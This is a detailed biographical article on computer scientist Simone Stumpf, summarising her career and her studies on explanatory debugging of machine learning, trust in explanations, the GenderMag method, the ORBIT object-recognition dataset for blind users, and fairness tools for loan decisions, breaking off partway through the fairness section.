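# Simone Stumpf: a research career from end-user machine learning to participatory AI auditing

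## Education, posts and professional standing

Simone Stumpf is a computer scientist and Professor of Responsible and Interactive Artificial Intelligence at the University of Glasgow. For about twenty years her research has focused on how people who are not AI experts can understand, correct and judge AI systems. She says on her Glasgow staff page that her prime aim is "to empower all users to use AI systems effectively".

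Stumpf's field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems and how to design systems for them. Most of her work combines HCI with machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from examples instead of getting them from a programmer. She focuses on end users, people who use a computer system but did not build it and need not know how to program.

In interactive machine learning, a person repeatedly sees what a model does and corrects it. For example, if a mail program files a message in the wrong folder, the user might move the message or tell the program which words should have counted, then see whether the next batch is sorted better. Explainable AI (XAI) provides methods for showing people why an AI system produced a given output. Stumpf and colleagues at Oregon State University combined the two in an approach they called explanatory debugging,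 in which the system explains its prediction and the user corrects the model by editing that explanation.

| Date | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | BSc, Computer Science with Cognitive Science | University College London (UCL) |
| 2001 | PhD, Computer Science | UCL |
| After the PhD | Research fellow | UCL |
| From 2004 | Research post (biographies differ on the title) | Oregon State University |
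| After the first Oregon post | User-experience architect | White Horse |
| From 2009 | Lecturer, later Senior Lecturer | City, University of London |
| By December 2021 | Academic post | University of Glasgow |
| By June 2024 | Reader | University of Glasgow |
| By October 2024 | Professor | University of Glasgow |

### The UCL doctorate

Stumpf's doctorate was about how people in a design team persuade one another to adopt a common view of what they are designing, not about machine learning. Janet McDonnell, who studies how designers and other professionals work in practice, supervised it.

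Stumpf (2001), in *Analysis and representation of rhetorical construction of understanding*, began by comparing four accounts of design: rational problem-solving, a social process, hypothesis testing, and experiential learning, in which designers learn about the problem by trying things and reflecting on the results. She judged the last to be closest to designers' experience of their own practice, but it described an individual designer. Members of a team have to do much of their rethinking aloud and persuade each other. Stumpf therefore treated team design as a kind of argument, and looked for the point at which a team arrives at a "team frame", her term for a shared view of the problem and how to solve it.

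To find such moments in a transcript, she needed labels for each remark's function. She took them from the New Rhetoric, a theory of argument that Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca published in 1958. It deals more with how speakers gain an audience's agreement than with formal validity. Her coding scheme had four main parts. To see how they differ, suppose a team is designing a bus shelter.

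- One member keeps coming back to the rain. In the theory's terms this gives a premise "presence": the fact was already on the table, and repetition moves it to the front of everyone's attention.
- Another objects that a longer roof will cost more. This is an association based on the structure of reality, since it leans on a link (here cause and effect) that the others already accept.
- Someone compares the shelter to a porch. An analogy of this sort is an association establishing the structure of reality. It proposes a link that the team did not have before.
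- A fourth member says that what passengers really want is to know when the bus will come, and that shelter only looked like the problem. This is a dissociation: it splits one notion into an apparent part and a real part.

Stumpf found that designers used these moves for different purposes. They gave statements presence to focus the team, and used accepted links to organise what they understood. They kept ideas flexible with analogies and similar devices. They used dissociation to try to reframe the problem, and the thesis covers both the attempts that the team took up and those it rejected.

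In the second half of the thesis, Stumpf proposed the "frame rationale", a record of how a design team's discussion unfolded: what the team was attending to, how strongly its members agreed, when a new notion came in, and where somebody tried to change the frame. Design researchers already had the design rationale, which records the options a team considered and its reasons for choosing among them. A team could use a frame rationale to reflect on its work during the project or afterwards. Stumpf also used questionnaires to study learning styles in three teams and how members had perceived the exercise.

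It was a small body of evidence, and the worked examples of coding come from the transcript of a design exercise. What gives the coding more weight is that Stumpf put it through a test of inter-coder reliability, which measures whether different people applying the same scheme to the same talk come out with the same labels. Stumpf and McDonnell (2002), in *Talking About Team Framing*, an article in the journal *Design Studies*, made this one of the method's selling points. The idea of framing came from Donald Schön, who had written about it eloquently but informally from the 1980s. Kees Dorst and Rianne Valkenburg had also described framing, again with less formal methods. Stumpf and McDonnell argued that rhetorical moves give an analyst something definite to look for, so that coders can agree on where a frame shifts. (Valkenburg had helped with the thesis, supplying transcripts, videos and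 time to talk about Schön.)

Stumpf and McDonnell continued to publish together until 2004. Their papers covered repertory grids, an interview technique for drawing out the categories a person thinks in, and the trouble people have in sharing metadata. One of the metadata papers is subtitled "I'm not thinking what you are thinking". The doctorate gave Stumpf practice in working with what people say while they work something out, a kind of evidence HCI researchers often use, though the continuity with her later AI research should not be overstated.

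### Oregon State University and industry

Stumpf changed subject in the United States. After her research fellowship at UCL, she went to Oregon State University in 2004. By 2005 she was publishing with the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich and others on TaskTracer, a system for predicting which task a computer user was working on.

Biographies give different titles for her post at Oregon State. Slides from one of Stumpf's own talks call it "Research Manager", while Digital Rheumatology's introduction to a podcast interview with her says she was "a post-doctoral researcher" at both Oregon State and UCL. Both may well describe the same job, since a postdoctoral researcher can also run a project. The slides also list a later, senior research post at Oregon State, alongside her time in industry and at City. The shorter biographies leave out this later post. Her publications are consistent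 with a long association of some kind, since she kept publishing with Oregon colleagues well past 2009, when she was already teaching in London.

Stumpf worked in industry as a user-experience architect at the agency White Horse, planning how digital products would work for the people using them. She also belonged to a consortium called End Users Shaping Effective Software (EUSES). Robohub's *Simone Stumpf* describes it as an international collaboration on technologies that let end users directly influence how software behaves. Her work since then has had much the same aim, with a focus on software that learns.

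### City and the move to Glasgow

Stumpf joined City as a lecturer in 2009 and later became a senior lecturer in its Centre for HCI Design. She led ORBIT, a project there on object recognition for blind people. According to the project's staff list, *Team*, she taught Inclusive Design on the master's course in Human-Computer Interaction Design. While at City, she broadened her research beyond explanations and interactive machine learning to include health information for people living with HIV, self-care technology for people with dementia or Parkinson's disease, and the problems novices have when building small electronic devices.

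Stumpf probably moved to Glasgow in the second half of 2021, though the records overlap. *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the project's dataset, still listed her at City. On 23 December of that year, Tsvi Kuflik, an information-systems professor at Haifa, circulated a call for papers for a workshop that he and Stumpf were organising with others. That call, *Workshop on Transparency and Explanations in Smart Systems (TExSS)* (Kuflik, 2021), listed her at the University of Glasgow, but the conference hosting the workshop listed her at City in ACM IUI's *Call for Workshop and Tutorial Proposals*. One of these two listings was probably out of date, more likely the City one, since it is easier to leave an old affiliation in place than to list a new one early.

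By 2022 Stumpf was clearly at Glasgow. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2022) gives her address as Glasgow, while two of her co-authors, Subeida Ahmed and Lorenzo Strappelli, were still at City. In a talk that July under the Glasgow affiliation, *Interpretability, Fairness, Controllability*, Stumpf (2022) argued that explainable AI had made great strides in making systems interpretable, but that involving stakeholders (anyone who builds, buys, uses, regulates or is affected by an AI system) in fairness and control "has lagged behind". Much of her work at Glasgow has addressed this lack of stakeholder involvement.

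Stumpf was promoted to professor between June and October 2024. On 10 June, the University of Glasgow's *Simone Stumpf* (2024), a profile for an event that autumn, gave her title as "Reader in Responsible and Interactive AI"; in the British system, a reader ranks just below a professor. By 11 October she was giving a seminar at the University of Edinburgh as Professor of Responsible and Interactive AI. In the seminar abstract, *Five reasons why we need interdisciplinary research for Responsible AI* (Stumpf, 2024), she said she would review existing efforts at responsible AI and "where they fall short", and show five areas in which other disciplines could help.

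At Glasgow, she belongs to the Glasgow Interactive Systems group (GIST) and co-coordinated the HCI course in 2024–25. Her doctoral students have worked on explaining health data, on fairness in interactive machine learning and on AI that persuades people to live more sustainably.

### Honours, service and funding

Stumpf is a Senior Member of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists, a grade that requires at least ten years of professional experience. She is also a member of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and sits on the steering committee of the ACM conference on Intelligent User Interfaces (IUI), where researchers in AI and human-computer interaction most regularly meet. She has published at IUI since 2007. She also lists positions on the editorial boards of *Interacting with Computers* (2021)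 and *Personal and Ubiquitous Computing* (2024).

Some of Stumpf's service has aimed to get explanation recognised as a topic in HCI. She organised a workshop on explainable smart systems at IUI in 2018 with Brian Lim, Alison Smith-Renner and others, and it ran each year through 2022 under slightly different names. She also co-edited the proceedings of the 2017 International Symposium on End-User Development, a field concerned with people who adapt or create software without being professional programmers.

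Stumpf's university, Glasgow, has confirmed one paper award in its *GIST News and Highlights* (2026). The journal *Information Fusion* gave its Best Paper Award to "Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0", a 2024 manifesto on open problems in the field. The item is headed "December 2026" but sits below the news for the first half of 2026, so the award almost certainly dates from December 2025. Luca Longo was the manifesto's first author and Stumpf one of many contributors, so the award reflects her place in the XAI community more than any single result of hers.

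Her grants are perhaps a better guide to how her role has changed. She was a co-investigator in charge of one part of the work on each of her two grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. SCAMPI (2017–2020, £1,006,003) was on self-care, and INTUIT (2018–2022, £816,126) was on sharing health data among people living with HIV. From 2019 she was principal investigator, at first on smaller grants from companies. Microsoft gave $193,000 for ORBIT, and Fujitsu paid for two projects on fairness (2019–2021, ¥21.5 million; 2022–2023, £163,000).

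The next project, PHAWM (2024–2028), lets people without AI expertise audit AI systems. Responsible AI UK, a national research programme, funds it with £3.5 million, more than three times the largest earlier grant. That money is shared among more than 30 researchers from seven universities, according to the University of Glasgow.

### Collaborators

The university's list of Stumpf's publications contained 100 items in July 2026. She wrote very few of them alone, and a handful of co-authors appear repeatedly.

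Yuri Nakao, of Fujitsu's Research Center for AI Ethics in Japan, has been Stumpf's main collaborator on fairness research since 2021. Stephanie Wilson, an HCI researcher at City, worked with Stumpf on trust in intelligent systems, HIV information, and design with people who have diverse needs.

Stumpf's collaboration with the Oregon group began earlier. Dietterich brought machine learning to the early projects and co-wrote papers with her up to 2009. Weng-Keen Wong, also a machine-learning researcher, co-wrote much of the work on user feedback between 2008 and 2015. Margaret Burnett, who studies how end users find and fix faults in software, co-wrote more than twenty publications with Stumpf, from a 2006 paper on what people want to know while debugging to a 2020 review of gender-inclusive HCI. Burnett also gave two guest lectures to Stumpf's group at Glasgow in September 2025.

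Stumpf was first author of the early studies of user feedback, in 2007, 2008 and 2009. Todd Kulesza, who was a graduate student at Oregon State, was first author of seven papers with her between 2009 and 2015, including the 2010 paper with "explanatory debugging" in its title and the 2015 paper that set out its principles. In this field the first author has usually done the largest share of the work on a paper, so Kulesza probably deserves the largest share of the credit for those seven.

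## Experiments on explaining and correcting machine learning

### TaskTracer

Stumpf's research on machine learning began with TaskTracer, Windows software that recorded what an office worker did at the computer and sorted the record by task. Someone writing a grant proposal could then call up the files, web pages and emails they had used for the last one. Jon Herlocker led the project at Oregon State, and Stumpf managed it.

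*The TaskTracer System*, by Stumpf, Bao and colleagues, describes software that logged files, emails, web pages, copied text and phone calls, including a speech-to-text transcript of the user's side of each call. Users told the software which task they were on by picking it from a menu, but they often forgot, as Dietterich, Herlocker and Stumpf (2007) acknowledged in *TaskTracer*, a set of slides on the project. The team therefore added a predictor based on naive Bayes, a method that scores each task by how often the words now on screen have appeared during that task before.

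The predictor was right 25% of the time on the records of one team member, who had 81 tasks. Accuracy rose to 60% when the researchers removed uninformative events such as blank web pages. It reached 85% when the predictor guessed only if one task had a probability of at least 90%, though that figure excludes the times it made no guess.

A user who saw a wrong guess could pick the right task, and the program would learn from the correction. But the user couldn't tell the program why the guess was wrong. Most learning software had the same limit. A spam filter, for example, lets users mark a message as spam but not explain why.

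### Advice for an email sorter

To find out what people would say if they could say more, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, gave 13 students a pile of printed emails, some pens and a large table. None of the students had a computer science background. The 122 emails came from the account of an employee at Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. Two algorithms had already sorted them into four folders, and each printout carried an explanation of the choice. The students checked the folder and said, or scribbled, how the computer could do better. They spent 15 minutes on each of three kinds of explanation:

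- A rule, such as "put the email in Resume if it's from this sender".
- Two lists of keywords, one that counted towards the folder and one that counted against it.
- A similar email already in the folder, with the shared words highlighted.

Nine of the 13 students found the rules easiest to understand. The keywords did fairly well, although nobody said anything good about the second list. Only four students correctly predicted where the similarity method would put a new email. Preferences were more evenly divided. Seven students liked the rules best, and some enjoyed the similarity explanations because they opened with "Wow!". The rules also came from a more accurate algorithm (75% against 60%), which could have raised their ratings. The researchers found no statistical link between accuracy and the students' ratings, but with 13 people only a strong link would have shown up.

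The students made 331 suggestions, more than half of them about which words the computer should use. Others required knowledge that the text didn't contain, such as the fact that a sender was the company's chairman. Stumpf and colleagues estimated that existing algorithms could incorporate about half of the suggestions, though some of these would also require a store of common-sense knowledge. The students disagreed with the computer 28% of the time, and they were wrong in about a fifth of those cases.

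In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009) examined whether the students' comments about words would have made the computer more accurate. They replayed the comments through a naive Bayes classifier, tested it on 371 emails from two of the folders, and compared it with a classifier that learned only from the corrected folder names.

The researchers first treated the students' advice as constraints. The program had to give a positive weight to any word a student had called important for a folder, and it dropped any word a student had crossed out. Average accuracy fell by about 5% with the comments on keyword explanations and 3% with those on similarity explanations. Some students had named words, such as "enron", that the program had already identified. Some constraints also forced the program's other settings to worse values.

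Their second method, user co-training, added a second classifier to represent the student. It counted how many of the words the student had chosen for each folder appeared in a message. The two classifiers then went through unsorted mail together, and the messages they placed most confidently joined the training data for the next round. With the keyword comments, accuracy rose for 11 of the 13 students, with the largest gains where the ordinary classifier had sorted fewer than half the emails correctly. With the similarity comments, it rose for 7 of 12, which could easily be chance. The same advice could therefore help or hurt, depending on how the algorithm used it. The students took no part in the replay, so they could not see the effect of a suggestion and revise it.

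### Correcting a program while it runs

In *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009) gave users a working email program that they could question and change. It offered nine "why" questions, such as why a message wouldn't go to a particular folder. The idea came from the Whyline, an earlier tool that helped people find faults in ordinary programs. Part of the answer was a chart with a bar for every word, on a scale from "Required" to "Forbidden". When the user dragged a bar, the program re-sorted the inbox at once. The chart served as the program's source code, since users had no other view of its logic.

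Eleven pairs of students who already knew each other spent 40 minutes working on a shared inbox, talking as they worked. Pairs got stuck 29 times on average, with a range from 7 to 66. About 41% of these barriers concerned which word or message to change, and another 29% concerned how a change would affect everything else. The chart had around 16,000 words, and changing many of them made little or no difference. Pairs who trained one folder at a time had a further problem, because the rest of the inbox then started moving into that folder.

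Pairs of women met more barriers than pairs of men (33 per session versus 24), but they also examined more words and made more edits. With so few pairs, these differences are only suggestive. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether dragging bars works better than moving messages. It was useful for finding that people were willing to correct the program but didn't know where to start.

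The name "explanatory debugging" arrived with the next prototype, AutoCoder, which Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, designed to label segments of research transcripts. (Stumpf had labelled transcripts by hand for her doctorate.) Before building it they gave nine students paper transcripts with some deliberately wrong labels and asked how a computer ought to decide. The students talked about phrases, whole segments and links between segments, while many text classifiers looked only at single words. AutoCoder therefore accepted phrases and links as corrections. A session went like this:

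1. The user labels three segments by hand.
2. AutoCoder predicts labels for the rest and lists the features that most influenced each prediction, such as a particular word or a question mark.
3. Where a label is wrong, the user changes it. The user can also highlight the words or punctuation that should have counted, or delete a reason that looks wrong.
4. AutoCoder turns the highlighted material into a new feature with a high weight and predicts all the labels again.
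5. A dot appears beside every prediction that has changed, so the user can see what the correction did.

The researchers then compared four versions with 74 people, each of whom used two. The basic version worked as above. Another gave more detail about the program's logic, including how the absence of a word affected a prediction. A third gave more detail about the program's output, with a pie chart of its confidence and a bar that showed whether one label was crowding out the others. The fourth gave both kinds of detail.

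Only the version with extra output information did significantly better than a program that learned from corrected labels alone. The average improvement was 18%, but individual results ranged from 33% worse to 204% better. With the other three versions, many of the users' explanations made the results worse. This was true even of the version with everything, possibly because so many displays confused people.

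Two participants' reactions were also an early warning that users might trust the program too much. The pie chart was partly meant to alert users to doubtful predictions, but one participant said, "If I was undecided, the pie would help me decide." Another felt obliged to agree with the program.

### How much users need to know

A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works, and people need one to choose a sensible correction. In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested whether a better mental model leads to better results. They built AuPair, an internet radio service whose users could rate songs and give instructions such as "strongly prefer garage rock artists". Sixty-two people used it for five days. All learned the controls, and a randomly chosen half also had a 15-minute lesson on how the service picked its music.

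The group taught for 15 minutes scored higher than the untaught group on a comprehension test straight afterwards and again on the fifth day. People learned very little from using the service, as neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days. Even so, the untaught group became more confident that they understood it. Twenty-two of the 30 people in the taught group gained confidence in using computers generally, compared with 16 of the 32 in the untaught group.

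The taught group was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists, and a person's final comprehension score didn't predict satisfaction. People whose scores improved most during the study were somewhat more satisfied, but this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053), and improvement accounted for only about 6% of the variation in satisfaction. The abstract overstates this result when it calls these participants "significantly more likely" to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. The study is good evidence that ordinary users can learn how such a system works, but only weak evidence that learning this gets them better recommendations.

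In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separated two qualities of the explanations software gives of how it works. Soundness is how truthful each part of the explanation is, and completeness is how much of the system it covers. An explanation that accurately describes only three of the seven song features a recommender weighs is sound but incomplete. An explanation that substitutes a simpler process for the real one is less sound.

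Seventeen people each listened to up to eight recommended songs and received explanations on paper. The recommender found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by the combined vote of 100 decision trees (chains of yes-or-no tests on features such as loudness and tempo). One group got explanations high in both qualities, one got explanations with medium levels of both, and the other two got explanations high in one quality and low in the other.

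The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overload people and the medium ones to work best. Instead, people with the fullest explanations had three of the four best mental models, while most of the medium group were near the bottom. Complete but oversimplified explanations came second for understanding but received the three lowest trust scores. One participant couldn't see why the computer kept going back to loudness. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice. Each group had only four or five people, so the ranking could change in a larger study, but the result is evidence against the habit of keeping explanations to a single line.

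### The principles and a worked example

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) turned these findings into eight principles, four of them about explaining. Stumpf was the last of its four authors. Explanations should be iterative, so that users learn in small steps as they work, and they should be sound and complete. They should also not overwhelm users, which is in tension with completeness and tends to favour simpler models.

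The other four principles are about correcting the model. Explanations should be actionable, so that the user can change the model by changing the explanation. Changes should be reversible. The system should always honour the user's feedback, and it should show the effect of even a small change. User co-training had improved accuracy in the 2009 replay, but it could fail to honour feedback. It blended the user's setting for a word with its own, so a bar that someone had just moved could end up somewhere else. Kulesza and colleagues had avoided user co-training in their email program for that reason.

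An invented example shows how a correction works. Suppose a naive Bayes program sorts messages into hockey and baseball, and treats the two topics as equally likely before it looks at the words (it has "equal priors"). It has learned how probable each word is under each topic:

| Word | Hockey | Baseball |
|---|---|---|
| ice | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| pitch | 0.01 | 0.06 |

A message comes in about a hockey club's sales pitch for a new ice rink. The program multiplies the probabilities of the two words under each topic. This is "naive" because it treats the words as independent. Hockey gets 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and baseball gets 0.01 × 0.06 = 0.0006. Hockey's share of the total is 0.0002 ÷ 0.0008, or 25%, so the program classifies the message as baseball.

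The explanation shows the user that the word "pitch" caused the error. The user lowers its probability under baseball from 0.06 to 0.01. Baseball's product falls to 0.0001, so hockey's share rises to 0.0002 ÷ 0.0003, or 67%, and the message moves to hockey.

This arithmetic omits renormalisation. In a common version of naive Bayes, the probabilities of all the words under a topic must add up to 1, so the 0.05 taken from "pitch" has to go to the other words under baseball. Dividing it in proportion to their existing probabilities would raise "ice" under baseball to about 0.0105 and leave the message at about 65.5% hockey.

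The correction also weakens some other predictions. Before it, a message whose only telling word was "pitch" would have scored 86% baseball. Now it would score 50%, although "pitch" is a good sign of baseball. A user who looks only at the message on screen can easily make the program worse, so it is very important that the system shows what else has changed.

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested the principles of explanatory debugging with 77 people, using real messages about hockey and baseball. Some participants used a prototype with explanations they could edit, and the rest used a version that learned only from labels. Those with the explanations scored 52% higher on the researchers' measure of how well they understood the program, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This study is the strongest evidence among these experiments for explanatory debugging as a whole,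 because it compared the full approach with ordinary labelling and measured both understanding and accuracy.

However, the approach depends on a model whose parts a person can read and edit. A bar in the email program stood for one word in one folder. As Kulesza and colleagues pointed out in 2009, the predictions of neural networks are much harder to explain. A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights, none of which links "pitch" to baseball as the 0.06 above does. Users can ask such a model for its reasons, but its reply may not describe how it computed the answer. They can also tell it to behave differently, but no bar shows how much of its behavior the instruction has changed. The experiments from 2007 to 2015 show that people without training can find and fix faults in a small, readable model, but not whether the same people could do so with a language model.

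### Misplaced trust and later studies

An explanation can also make people trust a wrong answer. In *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) observed healthcare professionals using a prototype that suggested diagnoses for fictional patients with balance disorders. Fuller explanations of the facts behind a suggestion increased trust but also led participants to rely on the system too much. With less detailed explanations, participants doubted the system and relied on their own judgement, even when the system could have helped them. The level of confidence the system displayed made only a slight difference.

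This study was exploratory, but it complicates the 2013 result. Participants in the earlier study also trusted the fullest explanations most, which the researchers counted in those explanations' favour. Trusting a bad song recommendation wastes only a few minutes, but for a clinician the useful measure is whether trust rises when the system is right and falls when it is wrong, which a single trust score can't show.

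In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024), Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, with Stumpf as last author, found little support for closely tailoring explanations to individual users. They had 149 people use a system that flagged inappropriate online comments and explained its decisions. Of the many personal characteristics they measured, only age and openness to experience, a personality trait, affected how well people actually understood the system. This suggests that tailoring explanations by personality would bring little benefit, though it doesn't rule out giving different explanations to, say, doctors and software engineers.

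In more recent work with Aditya Bhattacharya and Katrien Verbert of KU Leuven in Belgium, Stumpf has studied how users can correct the data a model learns from, rather than the model itself. A nurse who can't read a model's weights may still notice an implausible patient record. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *EXMOS* with healthcare experts, 70 in a quantitative study and 30 in a qualitative one. Explanations of the model alone, such as which factors it relied on most, didn't give the experts enough guidance on what to fix in the data. Explanations of the data helped them understand what their changes had done, and combining the two worked best.

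In *Explanatory Debiasing*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) addressed data with too few examples of some patient groups, which makes a model less accurate for those groups. They involved 35 healthcare experts in generating extra data to fill the gaps, and found that this could reduce the imbalance without making the model less accurate overall. The participants in both studies knew medicine, if not machine learning, so the results are little guide to whether patients could do the same.

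## Design work with people who are often left out

Many participants in the early experiments were students, and they tried software whose purpose the researchers had already decided. At City, Stumpf kept running experiments, but she also began working with particular groups of people while a system was still being designed. Some of this work was co-design, in which the people who will use a system or be affected by it help design it. The papers listed in City Research Online's *Items where City Author is "Stumpf, Simone"* range from how people with HIV track their own health to how people with visual impairments share spaces with their guides.

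A workshop with a dozen people can reveal needs and obstacles the researchers hadn't thought of, and a field trial can show whether a procedure is workable, but neither can establish how common a need is. Finding out whether a released system had improved would require measuring it in use, and the projects below mostly stopped before that point.

### GenderMag

GenderMag is a procedure for finding places where software suits some people's way of working and trips up others. Burnett, Stumpf and six colleagues published it in 2016. It draws on earlier research suggesting that men and women differ, on average, in five "facets" of how they use software:

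- Motivation: whether someone uses technology to get a task done or partly for fun.
- Information processing: whether they read everything first or act on the first promising lead.
- Self-efficacy: how confident they are that they can manage an unfamiliar program.
- Attitude to risk: how willing they are to press a button without knowing what it does.
- Learning style: whether they prefer step-by-step instructions or tinkering.

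The method assigns these facets to fictional users called personas. Abby uses technology to get her tasks done, reads before she acts, doubts her computer skills, avoids risk and likes instructions. Tim is nearly her opposite, and Pat falls between them.

A software team picks a persona, such as Abby, and a task, then works through the task step by step. The team asks whether Abby would have thought of each subgoal. For each action, it asks whether she would know what to do and whether she would know afterwards she had done the right thing. The team writes down the answers and which facets they depend on. Suppose a travel site shows the full price only after the customer presses "Start booking". Tim presses it to see what happens, but Abby may worry that she is committing to a purchase, so the team records a problem and links it to her attitude to risk.

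In the evaluation, software practitioners with no background in gender research used GenderMag to find real, fixable problems, which makes it a workable inspection method. But a team that finds a problem for the persona Abby still doesn't know how many of its customers share it.

One objection is that a cautious woman called Abby and a confident man called Tim could entrench the stereotypes the method is meant to counteract. The designers responded by creating two versions of Pat, Patricia and Patrick, with identical facets, to show that the facets matter for the software whatever the user's gender. This reply is reasonable but partial, because Abby and Tim still match the averages for their genders. In 2019 Christopher Mendez, Burnett, Stumpf and others extended the approach in InclusiveMag, a method for creating similar methods for other groups.

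### ORBIT

When ORBIT began in 2019, phone apps could name common things such as chairs for a blind user, but they couldn't pick out that person's own keys. A teachable object recogniser lets the user add such things by filming them. It works roughly like this:

1. Developers train a model on many people's objects, with only a few videos of each, so that it learns which visual features help to tell objects apart.
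2. The user films a few short videos of each of their own things and names them.
3. The model turns the video frames into lists of numbers that describe how they look. One of the simpler methods then averages the lists for each object.
4. When the user points the phone at a table, the model labels each new frame with the object whose average is nearest.

With two numbers per frame, the average for the user's keys might be (2, 1) and the average for their wallet (6, 5). A new frame at (3, 2) is about 1.4 units from the keys and 4.2 from the wallet, so the app labels the frame "keys". Real systems make the same comparison with many more numbers.

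The first step needs videos like the ones blind people will actually take, in which objects may be blurred or partly out of view. The closest existing collection had no videos, only photographs of 19 objects taken by one sighted person and one blind person. With funding from Microsoft, Stumpf's team set out to gather a much larger collection of videos from people who are blind or have low vision. *Disability-first Dataset Creation* (Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues, 2021) describes how they did it. "Disability-first" means building something for disabled people from the start, which might later help everyone else, instead of adapting a mainstream dataset.

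The team began with a pilot study in the homes of eight blind and low-vision people. The participants easily thought of things to film, and they understood the difference between a training video, which shows the object alone, and a testing video, which shows it among other things. The team then asked volunteers around the UK to film ten objects each, with eight videos per object, or 80 videos per person.

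The team recruited collectors through social media, personal contacts, a charity and a college for blind students, and offered a £50 voucher. Collectors received written instructions with a short introduction to machine learning, and could ring for help or join online training sessions. To film a training video, a collector kept one hand beside the object as an anchor, held the phone close, and drew it slowly back to the shoulder. They then turned the object and repeated the movement. The app ticked every five seconds to help with timing. A researcher checked each video for private information, such as a name on a card, and rejected videos in which the object never came into view. The team accepted blurry videos because the recogniser would have to work with blurry footage too.

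This first phase was much harder than the team had expected from the pilot. They had hoped for 100 collectors and got 48. Another 64 people showed interest but dropped out, 43 of them after receiving the instructions and 21 after downloading the app. Only two collectors filmed all ten objects completely, and 17 didn't complete any. People struggled to think of ten objects and to remember the filming techniques. In the pilot, a researcher had been in the room, and each person had filmed only five objects.

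Theodorou and colleagues then used the videos they had to work out how much they could stop asking for. They trained a recogniser on different parts of the collection:

| What they changed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One training video per object | 36.2% |
| Two training videos | 43.6% |
| Four training videos | 46.6% |
| Six training videos | 46.3% |
| No more than five objects per person in training | 41.2%, against 46.3% with no limit |
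| Testing on videos that pan across a scene | 27.2%, against 46.3% for videos that draw back from the object |

A fifth and sixth training video therefore seemed to add nothing. For the second phase, the team dropped panning and asked people in several countries to film five objects, with five training videos and two testing videos of each. It also simplified the instructions and replaced the voucher with a £25 donation to charity.

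The second phase added roughly 200 objects from about 50 people, or four each out of the five requested. In the first phase the average had been eight out of ten. By this crude measure, the completion rate was about the same, though the shorter list required much less work. The team changed the task, the reward and the countries at the same time, so it's impossible to tell from these figures which change mattered. The method is the more useful lesson, because researchers often ask participants for as much data as they can get, while this team tested which requests were worth a disabled volunteer's time.

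Stumpf's Glasgow profile gives ORBIT's size as 4,733 videos of 588 objects from 97 collectors. The published benchmark, a fixed test for comparing recognition methods, has 3,822 videos of 486 objects from 77 collectors. The profile's figures cover everything the team accepted, while the benchmark contains what was left after filtering. Massiceti and colleagues removed 504 panning videos, 20 videos shorter than a second, and 387 videos of objects that lacked at least two training videos and one testing video. (Their count of removed objects would leave 483, not 486, so the paper has a small error somewhere.) They also merged collectors who had filmed only one object with other collectors, so the benchmark treats the 77 people as 67 users.

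The benchmark was difficult in 2021. The four methods that Massiceti and colleagues tried correctly labelled 65% to 71% of frames when the object was alone, but only 50% to 54% when it was among other objects. For some users, one method's accuracy fell to about 25%. An average across users would not show this, though it matters a great deal to the people affected. These results are from small models working on frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so they are a poor guide to what current AI can do.

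The dataset has outlasted those models. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) used 1,069 of its clips to test models that handle both images and text. The collection has gaps because most collectors came from rich countries and all needed an iPhone. Its reuse shows that researchers find it valuable, but not that blind people now have a better recogniser.

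### SCAMPI and INTUIT

Stumpf also used co-design in two health projects that dealt with more private parts of people's lives. SCAMPI was for people with dementia or Parkinson's disease. According to her staff page, she led the co-design of an app for setting and tracking the goals and activities in a self-care plan, and contributed to work on recognising activities from sensors. In INTUIT, she led the research into what people living with HIV thought about trust, identity, privacy and security when sharing health data with one another. Trust matters a great deal here because people cannot take back a disclosure of their HIV status. The research fed into the design of an app for managing personal information.

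### Fairness in loan decisions

Stumpf's fairness research began in 2019 with COFAI, a Fujitsu-funded project to design interfaces for inspecting whether an AI system is fair. Most tools of this kind were for data scientists. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, also consulted loan officers. They held two online workshops with six loan officers from an Italian bank and two with six of its data scientists, and gave both groups 1,000 real, anonymised loan applications to examine.

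The data scientists mostly wanted fairness metrics, formulas that measure whether a model treats groups or individuals alike by a given definition. They preferred group metrics, such as one comparing men's and women's chances of getting a loan. Comparing individuals seemed too subjective to them, and one data scientist asked, "How do we assess that two people are similar?"

The loan officers worried more about individuals, above all whether an applicant could afford the loan. One asked why someone who could afford the repayments should get a different answer for a car than for healthcare. Another, who had worked in a small-town branch, thought knowing the customers gave staff information a model would lack.

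Both groups wanted to see acceptance rates for different kinds of applicant, compare similar applications that had different outcomes, and know how the software had calculated its figures. They also liked a diagram of how one factor influences another. It could show, for example, that gender had no direct effect on a decision but affected the credit risk rating, which in turn affected the decision. A data scientist pointed out that someone has to decide whether that indirect effect is acceptable.

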